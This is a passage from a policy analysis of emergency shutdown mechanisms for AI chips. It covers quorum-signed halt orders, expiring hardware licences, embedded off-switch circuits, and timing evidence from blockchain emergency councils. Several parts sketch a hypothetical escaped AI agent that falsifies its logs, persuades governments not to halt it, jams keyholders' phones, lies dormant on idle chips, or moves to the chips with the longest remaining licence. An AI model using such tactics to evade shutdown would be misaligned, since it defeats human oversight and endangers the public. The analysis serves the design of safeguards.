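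Repeated halts are a harder problem. Two keyholders could extend a halt indefinitely by signing a new 12-hour order twice a day, and the seven-government rule would then have no effect. Emergency powers often last longer than intended. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

Under Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the successor to GateSeal, a committee that pauses a contract loses its right to pause that contract again. A chip could likewise ignore a second short halt until seven governments restore the emergency group's power. But an attacker could steal two keys, trigger a false alarm, wait twelve hours and then release a dangerous agent while the quick halt is unavailable. Allowing two or three short halts a month would make this attack harder, but abuse of the power could then cause a longer total shutdown. The seven governments would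 also have to restore the group's power urgently, even after an embarrassing mistake.

The power to halt can expire before it is needed. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange. Elem and Talmon report that the team paused the newer pools in time but could not pause some older ones, because its authority to do so had expired after a fixed period. If an emergency group has a yearly mandate, someone needs to renew that mandate before it runs out.

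Two signers are easier to deceive than seven, and both may be looking at the same false logs. The larger group has twelve hours to find the error, which is an advantage over an order with no end date. An agent might also make its logs look harmless and persuade six governments not to extend the halt, in which case it would be running again that afternoon.

An official could also misuse the power by threatening a halt. Bove noted that the possibility of another shutdown could create uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The company had already quarrelled with the Defense Department over its refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. A twelve-hour limit weakens such a threat but doesn't remove it, because a halt on the morning of a share sale or a military operation could do lasting damage. Requiring the two signers to come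 from different governments would reduce this risk.

These replies are strongest for chips in the signing government's own territory, where the country's courts and voters can punish a wrongful halt. For chips abroad, an expiry date does not remove the objection to foreign control.

### A fast decision that nobody can carry out

An order signed quickly can still stall in the courts or in execution. In a Brown University report of October 2026, Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved did not cooperate, the government would realistically have to go to court. The report covers power cuts within the United States, not signed orders to chips, but several of the obstacles would be the same.

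Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. The data centre's operator could switch the machines off, but might refuse or be unreachable, and obtaining a court order takes time. Cutting the network connection instead would require contacting many private companies, and missing one could leave the agent a way out.

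H.R. 9917 would help little here. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little to fall under the bill, and a data centre that only rents out space does not operate the AI system. The Secretary could order the original developer to act within minutes, but the developer would have nothing to switch off.

Supporters of a small quorum can answer that a signed halt order is designed to work without the cooperation of the developer or the firm, because the chip checks the order itself. However, the data centre could still block the signal. The design also requires a law that lets somebody sign an order against hardware owned by a company that has done nothing wrong. Without such a law, the owner's lawyers could ask a judge to block the order before the two keyholders have finished checking the evidence.

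## The case for letting permission lapse instead of signing a halt

Supporters of expiring licences want AI chips to run only while a quorum keeps renewing their permission. A data centre operator can filter out a halt order even if every government has signed it. Filtering out licences would not keep the chips running, because each chip stops when no fresh licence arrives. For this reason Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch.

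Letting permission lapse also changes what an attacker gains by cutting communications. Suppose the escaped agent in the imagined incident knocks out several keyholders' phones. The agent gains time if the chips stop only on a signed order, but if they need a licence that those keyholders can no longer sign, the chips it runs on will shut down when the current licence expires.

Licences could also reassure a government that fears a rival will keep its chips running through a halt. If every chip needs a licence from the same international quorum, no government can renew its own chips' licences alone. But chips made without the mechanism would keep running.

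### From smuggling to emergencies

Chip licences were first proposed as a way to enforce export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to every high-performance data centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had a current operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A regulator could disable a smuggled chip by declining to renew its licence. CNAS estimated that leading firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years.

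A later working paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), suggested that several governments and companies might have to agree before a licence is issued. It added that licensing does not imply the ability to shut chips down at will, and it did not advocate such an ability. CNAS wanted chip owners to have predictable access. The hardware would allow an emergency quorum to stop renewing everyone's licences, but CNAS did not endorse that use. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by contrast, suggested that regulators could delay licences broadly if an AI system showed very dangerous capabilities.

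### Inside an embedded off-switch

The most detailed hardware design comes from the same researcher. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does one simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data, and works only while it has a usage allowance. The allowance is topped up in five steps:

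1. A random-number circuit inside the block generates a nonce 128 bits long.
2. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to whoever signs licences.
3. The signers approve a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the licence against its nonce and against a public key fixed in its wiring. If both checks succeed, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

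A chip with even a few dead blocks produces faulty results. To run a chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this for each chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. The chip holds only public keys, so taking it apart reveals no secret that could be used to sign licences.

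The nonce prevents owners from stockpiling licences. Petrie's earlier design runs in firmware (a chip's built-in software) and gives each licence a serial number. This stops a chip from using the same licence twice, but it doesn't stop the owner from saving unused ones. Petrie's example licence covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is 6 to 12 days at one to two billion cycles a second, so ten saved licences would keep a chip running for two to four months after the signers stopped. Petrie suggested that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

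Nobody can sign a licence for a nonce that a security block has not yet generated. But an owner could still build up a large allowance inside the block by loading one licence after another. The signers would struggle to notice, because a purely random nonce does not identify the block that generated it. A maximum allowance built into each block would prevent this stockpiling.

Petrie doesn't specify who should sign the licences, but recommends a quorum because a thief who stole the only signing key could keep any number of chips running. The paper also suggests, as future work, requiring several independent parties to agree before a chip may run. The firmware paper mentions two-thirds of approved regulators as a possible threshold.

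### How long chips run after a refusal

Suppose each licence lasts L hours and chips renew at different times, spread evenly over the day. When the quorum stops renewing licences, some are about to expire and others have just been renewed, so the average chip stops after L/2 hours and the last one after L hours. If all chips renewed at the same moment, they would stop together after anywhere from zero to L hours.

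Petrie does not settle on one value for L. The 2025 paper estimates how often two nonces would coincide by assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years, so each licence would last about 12 hours. (Those figures multiply to about 3.6 trillion licences, a tenth of the total the paper gives, but the chance of a coincidence is negligible either way.) Elsewhere the paper mentions daily and monthly licences. The table shows what each choice would mean for a million chips.

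| Licence length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Licences to sign per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 280,000 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 69,000 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 23,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1,700 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 130 |

In the imagined incident, the 5-of-7 quorum signed its halt order two and a half hours after the request. A 12-hour licence would usually take longer than that to expire. An escaped agent that could choose where to run would also move to the chips with the most time left, so the last chip's stopping time matters more than the average.

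These times assume that chips run at full speed. Petrie's allowance counts operations rather than hours, so an idle chip keeps its allowance, and an agent could lie dormant on it for a week and then use what remained. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant that would prevent this by measuring time with a secure clock. Petrie's allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before it could restart any of its AI chips.

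### Four keyholders can stop every chip

A high threshold makes licences easy to withhold, as in the earlier example of five governments. If every licence needs signatures from nine of twelve governments and four refuse, only eight can sign and no chip can renew its licence. Four governments can therefore halt the chips by refusing to sign, as they could by signing a halt order that needed four of twelve signatures. The chips also stop if all four are unreachable throughout the renewal window, which runs from when a chip can first request a new licence until its old one expires.

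Designers who want nine of twelve governments to agree before chips stop would have to set the licence threshold at four signatures. In general, a licence that needs n − m + 1 signatures is as hard to halt as an m-of-n halt order. But a low threshold makes a halt easier to defeat. A thief with four keys could keep an escaped agent's chips licensed while the other eight governments tried to stop them. If the licence needed nine signatures, the thief would need nine keys.

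Supporters of licences can accept this trade if they think an unnecessary halt does much less harm than a missed one. That view becomes harder to defend as essential services depend more on AI chips.

### Outages and grace periods

A cut cable, a faulty software update or a storm could block renewals and stop chips as effectively as a decision to halt them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that even rare false alerts can cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. Renewal failures would add up similarly. If one renewal in a million fails, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 12-hour licences would lose a chip about every five days. With one-hour licences, it would lose two or three chips a day.

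Early renewal would prevent many accidental halts. If chips renewed their 12-hour licences when four hours were left, a seven-hour outage would stop only a quarter of them, because the rest could still renew before their licences expired. But a chip that had just renewed would have 16 hours left, and the average chip would have ten, so a genuine halt would take four hours longer, both on average and at worst. Shortening the licences to eight hours would bring the maximum back down to 12 hours, but chips would have to renew three times a day instead of two.

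Early renewal would also give some warning. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for states that voluntarily bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. If each state promised to renew well before the period ended, the others would notice a missed renewal while the old rules still applied. Governments could use the four hours to find out whether a silent keyholder was refusing or offline.

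A grace period would let chips keep running after their licences expired. But a chip cannot distinguish signers who have refused from signers who are unreachable, so a six-hour grace period would add six hours to every halt. The quorum could sign a message cancelling the grace period, but an operator could block that message, just as it could block a signed halt.

Essential services could be exempt from expiry. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could approve particular workloads in advance, such as one AI model with specified safeguards, and that chips could keep running these after their licences expired. Most chips that serve users might then need no licence in ordinary times. A hospital's approved model would keep running through an accidental halt. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release, and an approval that nobody can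 revoke would keep the model running even if the model caused the emergency.

### Blackmail and lost keys

If licences last 12 hours and need nine of twelve signatures, any four governments can threaten to stop the chips at each of 730 renewals a year, whereas a minority can block a halt order only during an emergency. They might demand an end to sanctions or a share of another country's technology. Carrying out the threat would stop their own chips too, but a government with few AI chips would lose much less than one whose economy depended on them. States that lag behind in AI could also use the threat to slow the leaders. Some supporters might welcome that as a check on a dangerous race, but it would make the leading states much less likely to join.

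A lower licence threshold would make blackmail harder, but a thief would need fewer keys. Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips as a precaution against theft. Giving each batch separate keyholders too would limit how many chips any one minority could stop, but the quorum for one batch might then keep licensing its chips after the others had stopped.

Permanent loss of keys could do even more damage. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every signing key would disable the chips for good. Under a 9-of-12 rule, destroying four keys and their backups would be enough, because the public keys in the chips' wiring could not be replaced. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

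### Pressure for longer licences

Chip owners would probably press for longer licences, and some technical advice would support this. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand on a storage device. A three-day licence would allow that, but half the chips would still be running a day and a half after the quorum refused to renew.

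Memory also limits how often a chip can renew its licence. In the firmware design, a chip could record each used licence permanently in spare memory, but it might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. A hundred licences spread over five years would have to last 18 days each. The 2025 design uses random nonces, so it doesn't need this record.

Petrie and Aarne see a reason for shorter licences. If regulators used licences to make owners install new rules, an owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for three months. That might be tolerable for a change in reporting requirements, but an emergency halt would have to take effect far sooner. But regulators could start with 12-hour licences and lengthen them after the first costly outage, when few people would be thinking about a future emergency.

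### Machines that sign and people who can stop them

At 23,000 licences a second, people can't approve each one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, suggests that renewals could be automatic in normal conditions and denied when the risk is high. Each keyholder would run a server that signs renewals, and could stop the server.

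In the imagined incident, five of seven keyholders would have to sign each renewal, so any three could stop the chips by refusing. The keyholders in Tokyo, Beijing and Delhi have answered by 03:40 UTC. Suppose they finish their checks and switch off their servers at 04:10. With one-hour licences, the last chip stops by 05:10, fifty minutes before the 5-of-7 quorum finishes signing its halt order. With 12-hour licences, half the chips are still running at 10:10 and the last one stops at 16:10. Much of the speed comes from needing three people instead of five, and a 3-of-7 halt order would be faster for the same reason. Unlike a halt order, refusing to renew also stops chips whose operators have disconnected them from outside networks.

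Automatic signing largely removes the advantage of licences. If the keyholders are asleep or cut off, their servers keep signing and the chips keep running, just as they would while waiting for a halt order. An agent could therefore gain time by jamming the keyholders' phones and leaving the servers alone. The servers must also stay online all day, which exposes them to attack, and an attacker who broke into five of them could renew licences against the keyholders' wishes.

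A regular check-in would partly restore the default of stopping when permission lapses. Each server could stop signing unless its keyholder had confirmed within the past 24 hours that renewals should continue. If three of the seven keyholders disappeared just after checking in, their servers would keep signing for another day, and the last 12-hour licences would expire 36 hours after the disappearance. Hourly check-ins would shorten that delay, but the keyholders would need staff on duty around the clock, and mishandled shift changes in three capitals could stop every chip.

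## How long emergency quorums have taken

Halt orders, extensions and refusals to renew a licence all depend on people responding quickly to an alarm. The best records of how long that takes come from blockchain services, where small groups of keyholders have often had to stop a theft in progress and every transaction has a public timestamp.

### Response times in 52 blockchain emergencies

In a February 2026 study, Elem and Talmon collected 705 cases in which blockchain services lost money between 2016 and 2026. They judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601 of the cases and found that somebody had used one in 130. They could verify who acted, when and with what result in 52 cases.

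They sort the people who acted into three groups. A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders. A delegated body is a council or committee with a limited mandate. An open vote involves everyone who holds a stake in the service or network.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain the damage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
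| Open vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

These times run from the first credible alert to when the pause or freeze takes effect, so they leave out any time before anyone noticed the problem. In March 2022, thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and nobody detected the loss for six days. Time to signature covers only part of the measured interval, so the medians probably overstate it a little.

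The half-hour median is weak evidence about quorums, because a signer set can be one person with one key. A council that must collect several signatures looks more like a delegated body, and the study includes only nine of those.

Medians also hide the slow cases, which matter most in an emergency. When the actions are grouped by how much they stopped, the narrow ones took a median of 90 minutes and the broad ones 114 minutes. Both figures are far above the 30-minute median for signer sets, even though signer sets account for 38 of the 52 cases. The grouping omits actions against a single type of token. Unless those were unusually fast, many signer sets must have taken much longer than half an hour.

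The 52 cases also leave out the groups that failed to act. Nobody used an emergency power in 471 of the 601 cases where one might have helped. The project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Legitimate Overrides*, distinguishes services that had no such power from those that had it but did not act in time. A council that never reached its threshold has no containment time, so it can't lengthen the median.

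### Why the slowest groups score best

Much of the apparent advantage of slower groups in the table probably comes from the kind of case each group handles. A signer set usually tries to stop money from leaving during a theft. An open vote often comes after somebody else has frozen the money, to decide what to do with it.

In May 2025, for example, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The network's validators, who run the computers that process its transactions, froze $162 million by ignoring transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. Cetus then called a vote, which approved a software change to recover the money with 90.9% of the stake in favor. Elem and Talmon count this as an open vote with a success score of 73%, although voters would have had little to recover without the freeze. The community of Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, took about 30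 days to approve and carry out a similar recovery, which also relied on an earlier freeze.

Five cases are also too few for a stable average. The scores are 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%, so replacing one perfect score with a complete failure would lower the average to about 68%. The Legitimate Intervention Framework site lists a 77% success rate for open votes and gives their share of the cases as 11.5%, which would be six of the 52. One reclassified case therefore seems to explain the eleven-point difference from the five-case average. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the group is small and mixed, and that its success has more to do with recovery than containment.

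The website also reports that actions within 60 minutes prevented 82.5% of losses on average, while those after 24 hours prevented 10.9%. This would be strong evidence for a fast quorum if it were reliable, but *Legitimate Overrides*, an online post that introduced the dataset, gives 82.5% and 10.9% as the success rates for 2025 and 2024. It is very unlikely that both accounts are right, and the claim about speed fits badly with the high scores of votes that took weeks. Individual cases with public timestamps are safer evidence.

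### What an hour of delay costs

Elem and Talmon compare ways of organizing an emergency power with a formula. For a design d and a set of possible emergencies h, it is:

Expected cost(d) = centralization cost(d) + Σ<sub>h</sub> Pr(h) × [time(d) × damage rate(h) + blast cost(d)]

The centralization cost is what a service loses by trusting a few people with the power, even in a year without emergencies. Pr(h) is the probability of emergency h, and Σ sums over all emergencies. Each emergency does damage at a constant rate until the keyholders contain it. The blast cost is the harm the stop itself does to bystanders.

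Suppose there is only one kind of emergency for AI chips, with a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and it does 100 units of damage an hour. A halt costs bystanders 50 units. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the chips stop after half an hour and the centralization cost is 30 units a year. Under a 9-of-12 rule, they stop after two hours and the centralization cost is 5 units. With these invented numbers, the expected yearly costs are:

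- 2-of-5: 30 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 50) = 40
- 9-of-12: 5 + 0.1 × (2 × 100 + 50) = 30

The larger quorum is the better choice here. If the emergency does 200 units of damage an hour, the smaller quorum is better, with a loss of 45 units compared with 50 for the larger. The two are equally good at about 167 units an hour.

Because the formula multiplies damage by time, the average response time matters more than the median. Suppose the 9-of-12 quorum answers in two hours nine times out of ten and in 60 hours the tenth time. Its median is two hours, but its average is 7.8 hours, and its expected loss rises from 30 units to 88.

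The formula fits chips imperfectly. Elem and Talmon treat the blast cost as a single shock, reasoning that a three-hour pause doesn't do three times the harm of a one-hour pause. Idle chips, however, lose computing time in proportion to the length of the halt. A constant damage rate is also doubtful for an agent that copies itself, since ten copies could do more harm in an hour than one. The formula has no term for a wrongful halt, so a designer would have to count that risk as part of the centralization cost. Elem and Talmon estimate the centralization cost from a token's market value and the tone of online posts, but a quorum of governments has no comparable market value. They recommend using such figures as an aid to thinking, since nobody can observe them directly.

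### Two clocks for the Radiant theft

Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in an attack in October 2024. Elem and Talmon write that the attack began at 15:46 UTC and that Radiant's council had contained it on every affected network by 17:40. The response time depends heavily on which starting point is used. Counted from the start of the attack, it was 114 minutes, somewhat longer than for their typical delegated body.

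Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack*, a security firm's reconstruction, puts the start later, at 17:09:18, when the thieves emptied Radiant's markets on the Arbitrum network in one transaction. The Block's *Radiant Capital appears to suffer $51 million exploit* also puts it at about 17:09. Elem and Talmon don't explain their earlier time, which may refer to the attackers' preparations. Counting from the theft, the council needed about 31 minutes.

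Neither figure means the council saved the money. Radiant's automatic defences paused its market on Ethereum 17 seconds after the theft on Arbitrum, and its market on BNB Chain, another network, five seconds later. Eighty seconds after the second pause, the thieves still took about $18 million from BNB Chain, because they had gained control of the contract (the program that runs the market) and could replace the paused version with their own. Both large thefts were over by 17:11, almost half an hour before the council finished.

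Removing the compromised signers might have protected BNB Chain, as Hacken argues. But only 102 seconds separated the two thefts, and Radiant took 4 hours and 27 minutes to remove the signers. No quorum of people could have collected signatures in 102 seconds, even with everyone at a desk. Radiant also had to improvise to some extent, since it only introduced a dedicated multi-signature role for pausing its markets after the attack, according to Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem*.

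An emergency halt of chips could fail in the same way if an attacker had already replaced the software that carries it out. A public key in memory that nobody can rewrite gives some protection, but only if the circuit that checks signatures can also stop the chip without relying on the rest of its software.

### Arbitrum's nine of twelve signers

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum. A Security Council of twelve people, many of them from security and blockchain firms, can change its core software without a vote if nine of them sign. The council's reports on its emergency actions are the best public record of how quickly a 9-of-12 quorum can act.

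The clearest timeline dates from 13 October 2025, when the council had to change one setting to prevent a software bug from splitting the network. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) gives these times, in New York time:

- 12:23: the council receives the request over the messaging app Signal.
- 12:45: a joint call opens, and eleven of the twelve members are available.
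- 13:48: contributors to the project hand over the finished order for signing.
- 14:30: the signed order takes effect.

The process took 127 minutes. Gathering people took 22 minutes, preparing the order took 63, and checking, signing and executing it took 42. The order was one short command, repeated on two networks, and needed no outside audit. The decision was also easy, because the bug had put no funds at risk and the fix had no downside for users.

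A later action was far slower, although its final step took almost the same time. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May concerns a flaw that could have blocked future changes to the network's rules. The council learned of the flaw at 00:24 British time on 22 May, had an order ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May and executed it at 18:50. It had little reason to hurry, because any attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue, where the members could still stop it.

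More complicated orders take longer to check. In September 2024 the Arbitrum Security Council had to approve a full software upgrade. According to its *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024), members signed over about a day, each after examining the code. The council had enough signatures by the evening of 22 September but delayed the upgrade until 25 September so that people running the network's computers could prepare.

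| Arbitrum action | Request to finished order | Finished order to signed order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024: software upgrade | About 3 days | Up to a day | About 4 days |
| October 2025: one changed setting | 85 minutes | 42 minutes, including execution | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| April 2026: freeze of stolen ether | Unknown | Unknown | At most 58 hours |
| May 2026: block on one type of message | 65 hours 46 minutes | 40 minutes, including execution | 66 hours 26 minutes |

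The freeze in April 2026 is the closest of the four to an emergency halt, because the council acted against an opponent who could respond. On 18 April, thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues a token backed by deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) gives the time of the theft as 17:35 UTC. Kelp's own emergency signers paused its contracts 46 minutes later, at 18:21. The thieves tried to take roughly another $100 million at 18:26 and 18:28, but both attempts failed because of the pause.

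By then the thieves were converting the stolen tokens into ether, and 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum. The council moved it to an address from which only a decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it.

Published times for this freeze conflict. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 21 April, puts the freeze at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, which follows Arbitrum's first announcement, puts it at the same hour on 20 April. The later date cannot be right, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had reported the freeze by 12:26 a.m. on 21 April.

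*The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, shows from the transaction record that the ether moved at 03:35:08 UTC on 21 April (11:35 p.m. on 20 April in New York), 58 hours after the theft. That was nine minutes after the announced time, probably because the council's order began on Ethereum and had to cross to Arbitrum.

No public timeline shows when the council received the request or how the 58 hours were split between deliberation, preparation and signing. If checking and signing took about 40 minutes, as in October and May, they made up just over 1% of the total. The rest would have gone to noticing the ether, deciding whether to act and working out how. Arbitrum said it had completed "significant technical diligence" and received information about the thief's identity from law enforcement.

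Both the decision and the engineering were hard. Contributors wrote an order that temporarily replaced a core program on Ethereum, sent Arbitrum a message that appeared to come from the thief's address, moved the ether and restored the original program. This showed that nine people could move anyone's money on the network, so the council's members had good reason to think hard before signing. Several replies to the council's report praised the result but asked for published rules on when the council may use this power.

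The council could take 58 hours because the thieves didn't move the ether in that time. BlockSec found that they began spreading about 25,000 of their other ether, held on Ethereum, across many addresses at 08:05 UTC, four and a half hours after the freeze. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) also reported that the laundering picked up shortly after Arbitrum acted. The timing doesn't prove that the freeze caused the laundering to pick up. Still, an escaped agent that saw some of its chips stop would have a similar reason to move its remaining copies, so keyholders should stop as many of its chips as they can at the same time.

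Signers and voters at Money On Chain, a lending and currency service, both had to respond to the same flaw, so their speeds can be compared directly. Early on 16 April 2026, its developers learned of a bug that could let an attacker set false prices. According to Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* (2026), they confirmed the danger in under two hours, and a group of signers paused the service the same day. The developers had a tested repair ready on 17 April, but the vote to install it needed about 24 hours to reach quorum and then seven more days. Here, too, nobody exploited the flaw in the meantime.

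### Governments acting together

Joint decisions by governments leave much coarser records, and one of the better ones concerns emergency oil stocks. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, and oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell below 10% of their earlier level. According to IEA (2026), the 32 member governments of the International Energy Agency held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March and agreed unanimously on 11 March to release 400 million barrels. CGTN's *IEA members agree to release emergency oil reserves* (2026) reported the decision by 14:03 UTC that day.

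The 32 governments therefore needed at most about a day and a half once they met. That is fast for a unanimous decision, but the war was already ten days old when they met, so officials had plenty of time to study the market and consult their ministers. They also had an institution, created in 1974, that had organized five earlier releases, and governments could supply the oil on their own schedules. A halt order would give governments far less notice and no choice about timing.

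Governments can meet much faster than they can agree. The UN Security Council met on the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began but did not fully condemn the attack, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The United States, which took part in the attack, is a permanent member of the council and can veto its resolutions. A halt quorum could face the same difficulty if every bloc had a veto.

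Diplomats often can't decide alone, either. UN Geneva (2024) explains that comments on a draft Security Council resolution sometimes go back to members' capitals. A keyholder who needs a minister's permission would face the same delay before signing. Governments can move faster when the text is finished and supporting it has few drawbacks. After the United Arab Emirates sent a final draft resolution on Gaza to the whole UN membership, 97 countries co-sponsored it within 24 hours.

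### How far these times apply to chips

Some of the blockchain record should carry over to AI chips. A halt order is a short, standard message that engineers can write years in advance, so the 63 minutes of preparation in October 2025 could shrink to almost nothing. The other steps took 64 minutes. The council may have spent part of the preparation time studying the bug, so an hour is probably close to the best a 9-of-12 quorum could do. Reaching that time would also require most keyholders to be awake and reachable, as eleven of the twelve were that afternoon.

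Deliberation time is much less likely to carry over. Arbitrum's signers are technical people who can inspect the network's records themselves, and anyone can see a token theft on the public ledger. The evidence that an AI agent has escaped would be in a developer's private logs. A government official would need help to interpret them and might have to wait for an expert to wake up.

The signers' incentives differ too. Arbitrum's council members want the service they protect to succeed, and freezing a thief's ether does not harm honest users. A government that signs a halt stops its own companies' chips along with everyone else's. If the council needed up to 58 hours to act against an apparent thief, governments could easily take longer to stop an AI system whose owner insisted it was harmless.

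Governments can pay duty officers to stay awake, which a small team behind a blockchain service may be unable to afford. They could also authorize those officers in advance to sign when certain conditions hold. Nobody would then need to call the minister, but somebody would still have to judge whether the conditions held.

### A drill that would measure the delay

Some blockchain councils already rehearse emergency responses. A guide from the security firm OpenZeppelin, co-written by Lewellen, suggests that signers commit to a response time, such as pausing a service within 30 minutes of detecting a severe exploit, and that councils test them with drills and unannounced checks. The guide describes a 2023 exercise in which a team simulated false prices on Compound, a lending service, and signers paused the affected market, but it gives no times. It also advises councils to publish their response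 targets but keep drill logs private, so the most useful evidence may already exist in files that outsiders can't see.

The decisive test for chips would be a series of unannounced requests to the real keyholders at random times. Each request would include a package of evidence, and some packages would describe false alarms. The keyholders would sign with their real devices, using test keys that stop a small group of chips. The organizers would record when each keyholder answered, finished checking, decided and signed. They could then see whether a delay came from an unanswered phone, an argument about the evidence or a drive to a secure building.

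A single fast drill would be little evidence that a quorum is reliably fast. A quorum that fails to sign within four hours 10% of the time would still pass 29 drills in a row just under 5% of the time. So 29 straight successes would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but at one drill a month, 29 drills would take almost two and a half years. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 straight successes, which is more drills than any group of governments is likely to attempt.

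Drills would probably understate the time needed for deliberation, because stopping a few test chips does a government no harm. Records from real emergencies would help correct for this, and the Arbitrum council could supply an important one. Its members know when they received the request in April 2026, when nine of them were ready to freeze the ether, when the order was finished and when the ninth person signed. One reply to the council's report asked for that full timeline. An order written in advance would save chip keyholders most of the wait if the engineering took most of the 58 hours, but it would barely help if most of that time went to persuading nine people.

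## How threshold size and time zones change the odds

When Arbitrum's council opened its emergency call in October 2025, it was 12:45 in New York and early evening in Europe, and eleven of the twelve members were available. Nine signatures would have been much harder to collect at three in the morning, and a rule requiring all twelve would have made the council wait for the missing member. Nobody has recorded enough emergencies to measure the effects of the threshold and the time of day separately. Probability theory can estimate them, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumptions about how people answer.

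### Waiting for the ninth reply

Suppose a halt request goes to n keyholders at the same moment. Each independently takes τ hours on average to sign, including the time to check the evidence and decide. Suppose also that anyone who hasn't signed yet is always equally likely to sign in the next minute, however long they have already taken. Signing times then follow an exponential distribution, in which 63% of signatures arrive within τ hours and 86% within 2τ hours.

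With twelve keyholders and a τ of one hour, the first reply takes 1/12 of an hour on average, or five minutes, because replies arrive twelve times as fast from twelve people as from one. Eleven people remain, so the second reply takes another 1/11 of an hour. After eight have replied, only four remain, and the ninth reply takes another 1/4 of an hour. The average wait for nine replies is therefore 1/12 + 1/11 + ... + 1/4, or 1.27 hours.

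In general, the mean time to the m-th reply is

τ × (H<sub>n</sub> − H<sub>n−m</sub>), where H<sub>k</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k.

Computer scientists use this formula for jobs split among many machines, where work continues once the fastest few have answered. *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (2020) derives it stage by stage, and *Minimizing Latency for Secure Distributed Computing* (2017) bases it on a theorem by Alfréd Rényi. If everyone must reply, the formula reduces to τ × H<sub>n</sub>, a case that *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) proves separately.

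| Rule (τ = 1 hour) | Mean time to enough replies | 90% of requests succeed within |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.75 h (45 min) | 1 h 12 min |
| 7-of-12 | 0.82 h (49 min) | 1 h 15 min |
| 9-of-12 | 1.27 h (1 h 16 min) | 1 h 52 min |
| 12-of-12 | 3.10 h (3 h 6 min) | 4 h 44 min |

The final stage lasts τ divided by the size of the blocking group. A 7-of-12 quorum waits 10 minutes for its last signature, a 9-of-12 quorum waits 15 minutes, and a 12-of-12 quorum waits an hour for one person. Going from nine signatures to twelve adds 1 hour and 50 minutes, which is longer than the first nine take in total.

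The number of keyholders matters much less than the fraction who must sign. For large groups the mean time is close to τ × ln(n/(n − m)), which depends only on m/n. A 75-of-100 quorum would take 1.37 hours on average, six minutes longer than 9-of-12. A treaty could therefore admit more governments without slowing authorization much if it kept the same fraction. If all governments must sign, however, the mean keeps rising as more join, reaching 3.78 hours with 24.

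Nobody can check evidence instantly, so a more realistic model gives every keyholder a minimum checking time, such as 20 minutes, before the random wait begins. Because they all check at once, this adds 20 minutes to each mean in the table, whatever the threshold.

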